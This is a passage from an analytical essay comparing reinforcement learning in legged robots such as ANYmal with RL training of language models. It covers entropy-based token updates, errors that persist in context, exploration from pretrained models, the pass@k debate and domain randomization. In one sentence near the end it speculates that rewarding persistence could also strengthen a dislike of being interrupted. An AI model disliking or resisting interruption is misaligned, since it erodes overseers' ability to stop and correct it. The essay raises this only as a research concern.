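Wang and colleagues measured how much of a response is uncertain in this sense. They had Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, write over a million tokens in answer to AIME problems. At each position they calculated the entropy

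H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability of the j-th token in the vocabulary. If one token has a probability of 99.9 per cent and a single alternative has the rest, the entropy is 0.008. A 60–40 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.67. About half of the positions in the responses had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had one above 0.672. High-entropy positions often held words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which can open a new line of reasoning, while low-entropy tokens mostly completed words, code or formulas.

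Wang and colleagues then trained three models with DAPO in two ways, updating either on every token or only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model size | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top fifth | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
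| 14 billion | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| 32 billion | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training on one-fifth of the tokens instead of all of them did not harm the smallest model and improved the larger ones. Training the smallest model on only the remaining four-fifths made it much worse. The improvement was greatest on AIME, and the largest model gained 4.1 points across six sets of problems.

These results support the objection but don't remove the gap. A fifth of 10,000 tokens is still 2,000, and a discount of 0.99 per high-entropy token would reduce a reward at the end to about two billionths of its value. Entropy also measures how uncertain a choice is, not how much depends on it. The choice between "so" and "thus" may be uncertain but trivial, while copying a wrong number matters even when the model does it with confidence.

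The same objection applies to the robot, because placing one foot takes many joint commands. If ANYmal takes two strides a second, an episode contains 40 strides and the discount horizon covers four. But Wang and colleagues point out that conventional reinforcement learning usually draws every action from a bell curve of preset width, so there is no low-entropy majority of actions to set aside.

In agentic tasks, a more natural unit is the turn, which consists of reasoning, a tool call and its result. The 1,198 successful travel-planning trajectories that Wu and colleagues used as examples averaged 10,300 tokens but only 9.2 tool calls. ANYmal issues about nine joint commands in a fifth of a second. With a discount of 0.99 per call, the first call would still receive over nine-tenths of the final reward.

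| | ANYmal | Mathematical response | Travel plan with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 20 seconds | About 4 minutes at 50 tokens a second | Minutes, depending on the tools |
| Actions | 1,000 | 12,200 tokens | Up to 10,300 tokens |
| Discount horizon | A tenth of the episode | No limit | No limit |
| Rough number of choices | 40 strides | 2,400 high-entropy tokens | 9 tool calls |

(The mathematical response has the average length that the 32-billion model reached on AIME 2024 after training on high-entropy tokens.)

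The number of actions is a poor way to compare the two tasks, because a change of unit can make the language model's task much longer or much shorter than the robot's. The discount horizon as a share of the trajectory doesn't depend on the unit. ANYmal's horizon covers about a tenth of an episode, while the language-model recipes give the result full weight at every token.

Assigning credit by turn could also make credit over long runs more accurate. Each call would be rewarded separately, much as process reward does for the steps of a proof, so a search for flights to the wrong city would not share the credit for a successful travel plan. But it is difficult to tell which turn mattered. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long agent runs. The best result was 26.8 per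 cent on software engineering and 32.3 per cent on computer use.

Two human annotators agreed fairly well on where the first mistake was, so the task isn't hopeless. Rahman and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier that located mistakes better than the much larger models. When it chose among several attempts by the same agent, the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. They suggest that such judgments could also serve as rewards in training, but they did not update the agents' weights in their experiment.

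### Errors that stay in the context

A shove has little lasting effect once a robot has recovered from it. If each stride halves a deviation from the regular gait, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten strides. ANYmal's policy observes nothing of the past except its previous action, so once the robot is walking steadily again, the policy's input contains no record of the shove. Rudin and colleagues tried giving the policy a memory and found no improvement.

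A wrong sentence, by contrast, stays in the context, where it can influence every later token. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that omit a filter or use a wrong identifier, continue as if it were correct, and then patch later results without checking the original assumption. The resulting output can be wrong even when it is consistent throughout.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect with a simple task. The models had a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

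Independent errors can explain part of this. If every step succeeds with probability p, the chance of t correct steps in a row is pᵗ, which reaches one half after

ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. At an accuracy of 99 per cent, that takes 69 steps. To reach one half within 15 steps, accuracy has to average about 95.5 per cent or less, so it must have fallen after the almost perfect start.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. They scored each update relative to the previous total, so an inherited mistake did not count as a new one. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history, became less accurate when the history contained mistakes. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that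 a model trained to produce likely continuations tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

Qwen3 models that had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may shift a model from continuing its context towards succeeding at the task. The change may also have occurred because the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without this training, so the improvement may be due as much to what was in the models' context as to their training.

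Similar failures appear in tasks more realistic than the running total. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20 and 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning, though this required some subjective judgment. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also reports that inserting blocks of text into the context disrupted a counter that the model wrote and read back at every step far more than it disrupted the model's processing of individual steps.

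In small models, some of the persistence comes from copying. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters after a failed tool call. When the transcript included the call and its error message, the probability of repeating the call, among four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement produced most of the same effect, which suggests that the text of the call was the main cause. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition more common than leaving it in, because the model returned to the context in which it had first made the mistake. Much larger models may respond better to error messages.

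An agent's error can also persist outside the context. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong meal in a weekly schedule. They then edited the transcript and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. With a truthful note about the mistake that included the correct value, the models got 66 per cent of the remaining target entries right, compared with 51 per cent with a neutral note. But when the edited transcript showed the agent entering the correct value in the first place, while the plan still contained the error, the share fell from 50 to 44 per cent.

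Errors cluster in real agent runs. In the software-engineering and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. Across all their runs, agents that made a mistake went on to solve the task only 30.5 per cent of the time. The clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because hard tasks produce many errors anyway. Suppose nine-tenths of runs have easy tasks, with 1 per cent of steps wrong, and the rest have hard tasks, with 60 per cent wrong. Even if errors within each run were independent, a step would be about 15 times likelier to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues injected errors, which gives better evidence of causation.

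A record of past mistakes may also be useful. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type and 47.5 per cent of those of a different type. The agents may have learned from the earlier recovery, although some types of error may be easier to fix.

Because a language model's mistakes persist, practising on its own errors is more valuable to it than to a robot, which supports premise 1. This persistence also makes push recovery a less complete test of premise 4. After a mistake, a language model must recognise which parts of its record are still reliable and sometimes undo an effect in the world, whereas a robot back in its normal gait has no record of the stumble to correct.

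### From two seconds to several hours

Behaviour can last much longer than the discount horizon used in training. ANYmal's training gives almost no weight to rewards more than a few seconds away, yet the robot could follow the same speed command for an hour, battery permitting, because its observation includes the command at every step. If the operator changes the command, the robot follows the new one. A language model that has its instructions in the context can likewise return to them at every token. Neither needs foresight merely to stay on task, so ANYmal is relevant to claims about agentic language models even though those claims often concern aims that last for hours.

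Foresight matters when an agent must give up something now for a benefit much later. Suppose a detour reduces a robot's reward by 0.01 but prevents a loss of 1 unit of reward 20 seconds later. The best policy takes the detour if γ = 1 but skips it if γ = 0.99, because preventing the loss is then worth only 0.00004 when the robot chooses. A coding agent faces a similar choice when it can use 2,000 tokens to read documentation before changing a file. We can learn little about such choices from push recovery, because regaining balance begins to improve reward within a fraction of a second.

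The short horizon in locomotion training can be used to defend the argument. If reinforcement learning produces recovery even when rewards a few seconds away count for little, then training that gives full weight to the final result should favour recovery even more strongly. This is right about incentives, because with γ = 1 a repair at the start of a response keeps its full value even if the benefit appears only in the last line.

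For learning push recovery, the short horizon is more of a help than a handicap, because two seconds include most of the benefit of a recovery and leave out much of what happens later for unrelated reasons. The short horizon therefore doesn't make the robot's success stronger evidence about training over long horizons. A longer horizon makes more recoveries worth learning, but training still has to find them, as it does with outcome rewards.

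Long-range choices remain difficult for current language models. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested them at decision points in long tasks and found that accuracy fell, on average, as the consequences moved further ahead. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and raised it by 2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents choosing one step at a time made short-sighted early choices and rarely recovered, even in environments without randomness. Agents that looked ahead and compared whole trajectories recovered much more consistently. Neither comparison varied the discount factor in training, so its effect can't be determined from these results, but they are evidence against assuming that undiscounted credit is enough to produce foresight.

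Engineers could test the defender's reply more directly by training the same robot with several discount factors, then giving it disturbances from which it can recover only by first losing reward for five or ten seconds. The closest existing case is the robots that walked to a target for a reward at the end of the episode, and they had to wait only about six seconds.

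## Actions, exploration and the starting policy

Training can assign credit only to actions the policy takes. An untrained robot has to discover walking by moving its joints at random, whereas a pretrained language model writes plausible text before receiving any reward. Reinforcement learning may therefore create a new behaviour in the robot but only select an existing one in the language model, which would undermine premise 4.

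### Joint targets and tokens

ANYmal's action is a set of 12 numbers. During training, the policy network sets the centre of a bell curve for each joint, and the training code draws the target position from that curve. Suppose the curve for one knee has its centre μ at 0.50 radians and a standard deviation σ of 0.10, and the robot tries a target a of 0.58. The update moves the centre in proportion to

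A(a − μ)/σ²,

where A is the advantage. If the step went better than expected, the centre moves up from 0.50. This makes 0.57 and 0.59 more probable as well as 0.58, although the robot tried neither of them. Generalizing in this way usually works, because nearly identical targets produce nearly identical movements.

A language model instead picks one token from a fixed vocabulary, which for a large model might contain 100,000 tokens. The network gives each token a score, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. After the model samples token i in a response with advantage A, the update changes the scores in proportion to

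A(1 − pᵢ) for token i, and −Apⱼ for every other token j.

Suppose "however" has a probability of 0.05 and "therefore" has 0.60. If the model samples "however" and the response has an advantage of +1, the score for "however" rises by 0.95 units and the score for "therefore" falls by 0.60. A successful response never directly raises the score of a token the model didn't sample, even if that token would have been useful. A failed response raises the scores of the other tokens, but mostly of those that were already likely. Tokens share the network's weights, so updating one can affect related ones, but a model can't sample a slightly larger "however" the way a robot can try a slightly larger knee angle.

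Even if each joint had only ten possible positions, a robot's 12 joints would allow 10¹² combinations, ten million times as many options as the vocabulary has tokens. The number of options is not the main difference, though, because random noise around the joint targets is enough for an untrained network to start learning. This works because neighbouring combinations have similar results and even slightly better results earn a higher reward. When the command is to walk at half a metre per second, a robot that stands still scores 0.37 on ANYmal's speed term, and one that happens to lurch forward at a tenth of a metre per second scores 0.53.

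### What random tokens would earn

Random tokens would be useless for R1-Zero's task. Suppose a problem has a solution only 20 tokens long, and ten different tokens would be acceptable at each position. A model choosing evenly among 100,000 tokens would write an acceptable solution with probability

(10/100,000)²⁰ = 10⁻⁸⁰.

In 5.3 million responses, the number generated in R1-Zero's whole run, the model would produce about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁴ successes on average, so it would learn nothing from GRPO. Even a bare guess, with a one-token answer between an opening and a closing marker, would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and rewarding it would teach the model to guess.

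A pretrained model that picks an acceptable token 95 per cent of the time would write an acceptable 20-token solution in 36 per cent of its attempts. GRPO can learn from that success rate immediately. The model explores by sampling from its own probabilities, so it tries things that a person might plausibly have written, with the drawback that it rarely tries anything else.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Saying that a model "can" solve a problem therefore means little without a limit on attempts, which complicates any claim that training has created a new ability.

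### Plans written in the output

Many of a reasoning model's actions change only the text it will read next. Before booking a trip, a model can write that it will find a flight first and then a hotel. If Friday's flights turn out to be full, it can write that it will look for a train instead. Both plans stay in the context and can influence every later choice.

Joint targets can't do this. ANYmal receives its previous action as an input, but that is just the 12 joint targets it set a fiftieth of a second earlier. It can't use a knee angle to record that it should pass the next box on the left. It also can't try out a step without moving its leg, whereas a language model can work through a plan in writing and abandon it before calling any tool.

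A written plan can name a goal and describe what each action would lead to, so it may be the kind of representation that goal-directedness requires in the representational sense. But a model might write a plan and then act as it would have without the plan. Researchers can test this by changing the plan partway through a task and seeing whether the later actions change with it. If they do, the plan is helping to control behaviour, even though it is in the context rather than inside the network.

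This difference makes representational goal-directedness more plausible for language models than for walking robots. It doesn't make push recovery better evidence of such goal-directedness, because the robots could not write and revise plans.

### Walking with a linear policy

Two studies from the late 2010s show how little internal structure a simulated gait needs. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained policies for six simulated bodies that were popular test cases at the time, ranging from a swimmer to a humanoid. Their simplest policy was linear:

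action = W × observation + b, plus random noise.

Each motor's torque is a weighted sum of the current measurements. For example, a rule might set an ankle's torque to −300 times the body's tilt minus 50 times its tilting speed. If the body is still and tilted by 0.1 radians, the ankle pushes back with 30 newton-metres. If the body is still and upright, the ankle applies no torque. The rule has no memory and no intermediate step that could predict what a movement will lead to.

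Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used an even simpler method. Their linear policies had no noise in their actions. The algorithm explored by changing the policy's weights θ, running the simulated body once with a random change δ added and once with it subtracted:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ [r(θ + νδₖ) − r(θ − νδₖ)] δₖ

Here r is the total reward from one run, N the number of random changes tried, ν their size, and α the size of the update. If adding a change to the weights gives a higher reward than subtracting it, the weights move in the direction of the change. The full method also puts the measurements on a common scale and adjusts the step size to the spread of the rewards.

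The table gives total rewards per run. Rajeswaran and colleagues took the neural-network scores from published results. The 2018 scores are the best averages that Mania and colleagues found across all their settings and three random seeds, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Simulated body | Linear policy, 2017 | Neural network | Linear policy, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 | 365 |
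| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

The linear policies matched or came close to the neural networks on most bodies, but their scores are less impressive than they look. The humanoid earns 5 points for every step on which it hasn't fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000. Random search often found policies that stood still, until Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training. When they repeated the training with 100 random seeds, it succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on most bodies but only 20 per cent on the walker. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

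The gaits were also fragile. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that both linear and nonlinear policies trained in the standard way could walk well from an upright start, but fell after small pushes and couldn't get up. This matters for premise 1 because the training was on-policy. Every run began near the normal gait and, for most bodies, ended at a fall, so the policies had little practice in other states. On-policy training exposes a policy to its own errors only while it still makes them and the episode continues.

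They then started some runs from unusual positions, such as lying on the ground, and adjusted the rewards accordingly. The new policies got up and withstood pushes, although training had included no pushes. On the walker, a linear policy could get up and move forward, but its gait was inefficient. The best policy applied a trained linear layer to 500 fixed, random wave functions of the measurements, and it outperformed a conventional neural network. Recovery therefore required a policy only slightly more complex than a weighted sum of the measurements.

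This is good evidence that competent walking, and even some recovery, doesn't require a policy to represent the consequences of its actions. It supports the narrow reading of premise 3, that push recovery shows only behavioural goal-directedness. It doesn't establish that every walking policy is internally simple. The simulated bodies crossed flat ground with near-complete measurements of their own state, whereas ANYmal climbed real stairs using an imperfect map.

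The random-search result also reduces one of the differences between robots and language models. The algorithm uses only the total reward from a run, much like R1-Zero's single score, without information about what each step earned. The simulated humanoid still learned to walk. Unlike R1-Zero's accuracy reward, however, the total was graded, so staying up slightly longer or moving slightly faster earned slightly more. With the survival bonus removed, the total was still a sum of rewards for each step's progress. Even so, the humanoid needed about 143,000 runs on average to reach a score of 6,000.

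### Thirteen trained numbers

A recent result about language models involves an even smaller number. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, and froze all of them. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds a small adjustment to the model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W and describe its strongest directions. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many weight matrices can share. The best-known run used 13 of these numbers, which took up 26 bytes in total.

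Training these 13 numbers with GRPO raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to 91 per cent. Morris and colleagues give its score before training as 76 per cent in one place and 88.2 per cent in another, so the improvement was either 15 points or about 3. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on written solutions reached only 83 per cent.

In a separate run on harder problems, training 13 parameters raised the model's average score across six sets of mathematics problems from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent. Other researchers trained all 7.6 billion parameters and reached 55.2 per cent, so training just 13 gave about two-thirds of the full improvement.

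Nobody could write a method for solving word problems in 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge, and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Two of their other findings fit this. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models from the company Meta. The Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. (The starting models had also gone through supervised training on instructions, so pretraining doesn't deserve all the credit.)

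The number of parameters in a linear walking policy limits how complicated the walking can be, whereas TinyLoRA's 13 parameters limit only how much training changed the model. ANYmal's policy receives 156 measurements, so a linear policy for it would have 12 × 156 weights and 12 offsets, or 1,884 numbers. Those numbers would be the whole controller, and setting them to zero would leave the robot with no gait. Setting TinyLoRA's 13 numbers to zero leaves a model that still solves at least three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. The model's 7.6 billion frozen parameters may contain almost any amount of structure, including representations of goals, so the small number of trained parameters does not show that its behaviour is simple.

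### Choosing among formats from pretraining

It is hard to study how reinforcement learning affects abilities already present in a commercial pretrained model, because developers rarely disclose the pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The training text included mathematical documents and up to three collections of solved problems. The solutions in one collection, TinyGSM, were written in one style of code, those in another were in a different style of code, and those in the third were in ordinary English, so the researchers could tell which collection a model's answer resembled.

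They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Within one pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model previously trained on all three collections was writing almost every answer in the TinyGSM style. Its accuracy rose most during this switch.

The style that became dominant was usually the one in which the model was already most accurate, even when it wasn't the most common. One model began with 28 per cent of its answers in the TinyGSM style and 62 per cent in the other code style, yet TinyGSM became dominant. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the other code in pretraining, that style became dominant even though TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell. The 1-billion-parameter models tended to settle on ordinary English, even in one case where it was initially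 the rarest of the three styles.

Reinforcement learning also improved a model pretrained only on TinyGSM, so it can refine answers within a single style as well as select among styles. Still, the experiments show that reward can change behaviour rapidly by shifting probability between patterns learned in pretraining. Someone who saw only the finished model might think that reinforcement learning had created its way of solving problems.

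### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue and colleagues tested a stronger claim, that reinforcement learning gives a model no abilities beyond those of its starting model. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 2 per cent, but its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, is 92 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raises the success rate on the first problem to 50 per cent and lowers the rate on the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises to 25 per cent, while average pass@128 falls to 50 per cent. The model performs much better in practice, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

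Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

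A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Among 25 GSM8K problems that the starting model solved less than 5 per cent of the time, 24 had at least one correct line of reasoning. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same trend.

They also measured the probability that the starting model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled the ones the starting model was already most likely to write. This evidence is thin because it covers only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions outperformed its own starting model at every number of attempts. This evidence suggests that new patterns came from the stronger model's text rather than from reward.

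Pass@k has a weakness as a test of whether training creates abilities, because the result depends on how many attempts the starting model is allowed. In the earlier example of a solution with 20 even choices, the starting model succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises the probability of each correct choice to 0.95, the model succeeds 36 per cent of the time. Training has only amplified existing choices, yet the model now regularly produces a complete solution that the starting model would be very unlikely to produce in 1,024 attempts.

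### Longer training and earlier starts

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models had trained too briefly. The best-known work on this side is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), whose developers at NVIDIA argue that sufficiently long training leads a model to solutions that its starting model doesn't reach even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result.

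Long training is difficult because a model's outputs tend to become less varied, which leaves it less to explore. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a recipe that, like DeepSeek's, penalizes drift from a regularly updated reference copy. The starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs to write long reasoning. Improving on such a model would be evidence that the starting policy doesn't strictly limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, but it wouldn't show what reinforcement learning can do with a model that has only been pretrained.

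The penalty's effect is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty preserved some of the less common styles and kept pass@64 stable. In a test by Yue and colleagues, adding a weak penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The debate over whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities continued into June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argued that it can.

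Another way to separate the contributions of pretraining and reward is to begin reinforcement learning before pretraining has finished. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy with GRPO, supervised training on written solutions, or supervised training followed by GRPO.

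After only 4 billion tokens, GRPO alone raised the model's pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 per cent. From 10 billion tokens onwards, GRPO alone matched the usual sequence of supervised training and then GRPO, although the model saw no worked solutions during that stage. GRPO alone also improved pass@32, whereas in one example of the usual sequence, GRPO raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing in earlier studies came from the supervised training, which had already shown the model solutions to the same problems.

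That can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Bansal and colleagues allowed at most 32 attempts, while the starting model in Yue and colleagues' study sometimes needed hundreds to catch up with the trained one. A model pretrained on only a few billion tokens also has fewer rare solutions to lose.

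Training from the earliest copies was unreliable. The project's blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), says the early results come from the best of four random seeds, and some seeds brought no improvement. For the copy at 4 billion tokens, runs with a good and a bad seed earned nearly identical rewards during training but scored very differently on new problems.

Even an early copy of the model, trained on 4 billion tokens, had probably seen about 800 million tokens of high-quality mathematics, which made up about a fifth of the pretraining text. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and other reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning more than making the model four times larger did. A starting model's pass@k also predicted how well it would do after training. These results suggest that reward can extend a model's abilities,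 but that how far depends on what the model has already learned in pretraining.

The same dependence appears in agentic tasks. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applied identical reinforcement learning to models on three benchmarks. Some models had previously learned only by imitating expert actions, while others had also learned from their own interactions with the environment, without rewards. The second group finished ahead. Its lead grew during reinforcement learning on one benchmark and shrank on others, but never reversed.

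### Goal-directed patterns in human text

Because human text contains so many corrections, a model that predicts it well has to follow some failed attempts with new ones. (How often pretrained models correct their own mistakes is a separate, empirical question.)

This weakens premise 4. In the robots, reward turned random movements into recoveries, and nothing resembling a recovery existed beforehand. If reward in a language model mostly makes patterns from human text more frequent, the model may hardly need the process that the robots demonstrate. The robots' success is also of little help in predicting which of those patterns reinforcement learning will select.

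The conclusion about language models could still be true, and selection might make it easier to reach. Behavioural goal-directedness depends on what a system usually does. Suppose a pretrained model tries another approach after a failure in 5 per cent of its responses, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60 per cent. The trained model is behaviourally more goal-directed, even if Yue and colleagues are right that it has learned nothing its starting model couldn't do in 256 attempts. For this question, pass@1 matters more than pass@256. If a change of style that fits into 26 bytes can improve mathematics scores, a change towards persistence might be similarly small.

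Selecting among patterns learned from text can also strengthen features that the reward doesn't directly favour, a problem that robots don't have. When Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model previously trained only on TinyGSM, its answers settled on one kind of quotation mark in code comments. The choice didn't affect whether an answer was correct, so the reward can't have favoured it directly. By the same mechanism, rewarding persistence might also strengthen other traits that human authors associate with persistent people, such as a dislike of being interrupted. This is speculation from an experiment on code formatting, and studying push recovery can't help settle it, because an untrained locomotion policy has no human traits to strengthen.

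The navigation policy in *ANYmal Parkour* resembles a language model more than a pushed humanoid does, because it learned its detours by selecting and combining skills the robot already had. But engineers trained each of those skills for the course, whereas nobody chose the patterns of behaviour in human text with a particular task in mind.

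## Randomized simulators and language-model training tasks

A policy can practise only the recoveries that its training situations require. ANYmal's engineers set up many of those situations by varying the ground, adding errors to the sensor readings and shoving the robot at regular intervals. Developers of language models mostly vary the question and keep the model's environment the same. How much this difference weakens the inference from robots to language models depends on how much the shoves contributed to the robots' ability to recover.

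### Training across a range of simulators

No simulator matches the real world exactly, and a policy can come to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. The usual remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers vary the simulator's physics, sensor noise and disturbances during training so that the policy works across the whole range. Let ξ stand for one setting of the simulator, such as a particular friction and payload, and let G(π, ξ) be the expected return of policy π under that setting. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

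J(π) = E[G(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ),

where p(ξ) is a distribution that the engineers choose. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) identifies this extra average over simulators as the key difference from ordinary reinforcement learning. It is easy to add to an existing algorithm. According to *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023), the training code can simply draw new parameters at the start of each episode.

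The distribution of simulator parameters can determine which behaviour training favours. Suppose a fast gait earns a return of 3 where the friction coefficient is above 0.7 but only 0.5 on more slippery ground, while a careful gait earns 2.5 everywhere. If friction varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.25, about 27 per cent of the simulators are slippery and the fast gait averages 2.33, so training favours the careful one. If the engineers start the range at 0.6 instead, the fast gait averages 2.62 and training favours it, although it still earns only 0.5 on slippery ground. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) found that the distribution has a large effect on how well a policy works on a real robot, and noted that earlier researchers had tuned it by hand.

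Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated ANYmal a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25. They added random errors of up to 0.01 radians to the joint positions, 1.5 radians per second to the joint speeds and 10 centimetres to the ground heights, based on measurements from the real robot. Every 10 seconds, the simulator also pushed each robot by changing its body's velocity by up to 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction. Each robot therefore received about 72 pushes in its 12 minutes of training, and all the robots together received about 295,000.

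### Shoves beyond the trained range

If the finished ANYmal policy recovers from a sideways shove of 0.7 metres per second, it has practised this thousands of times. The recovery is partly interpolation, since the exact posture and timing may be new but the kind and size of disturbance are not. It still counts as goal-directedness in the behavioural sense, but it gives little reason to expect the policy to recover from other kinds or sizes of disturbance. Researchers have to test the policy outside its trained range to find out whether it can.

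Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025), in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, trained four-legged robots in simulation with a push of 50 to 150 newtons every six seconds. Some of their policies also set the stiffness of the joints, so a leg could yield to a push or resist it. In the test, also simulated, the robot walked at 0.3 metres per second and received one push of up to 300 newtons for 0.1 seconds. The strongest push delivered an impulse of 30 newton-seconds, twice the maximum in training.

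With one stiffness setting per leg, the robot stayed up after 99.7 per cent of pushes below 150 newtons and 85.7 per cent of pushes below 300. The second figure overstates how well it handled the stronger pushes, because it includes all the weaker ones. If the test forces were spread evenly from 50 to 300 newtons, the published rates imply the following success rates for each force band.

| Push force | One stiffness per leg | One stiffness per joint | Fixed high stiffness |
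|---|---|---|---|
| 50–150 N (trained range) | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| 150–200 N | 94 | 91 | 92 |
| 200–250 N | 76 | 86 | 68 |
| 250–300 N | 59 | 78 | 49 |

Recovery from pushes declines gradually as forces rise beyond the trained range. Of the three policies, the one with a separate stiffness for every joint did worst within that range and best at the highest forces, so success on practised pushes is a poor predictor of success on harder ones.

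A decline at high forces may reflect the robot's physical limits rather than a lack of practice. The cause is clearer for ANYmal on slopes. Its training included slopes of up to 25 degrees, and Rudin and colleagues found that the policy could not climb steeper ones. The velocity-tracking policy in their 2022 comparison climbed 35-degree slopes, which suggests that the 2021 limit came from the training rather than the robot's body.

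Other tests used kinds of disturbance that were absent from training. Ferigo and colleagues trained the iCub humanoid with constant forces, then threw fast-moving objects at it. The robot recovered in various ways, but the paper gives no success rate. One of Spoljaric's policies was trained only on a flat floor with loads of at most 3 kilograms, and a real robot using it carried 5 kilograms and walked on grass and sand.

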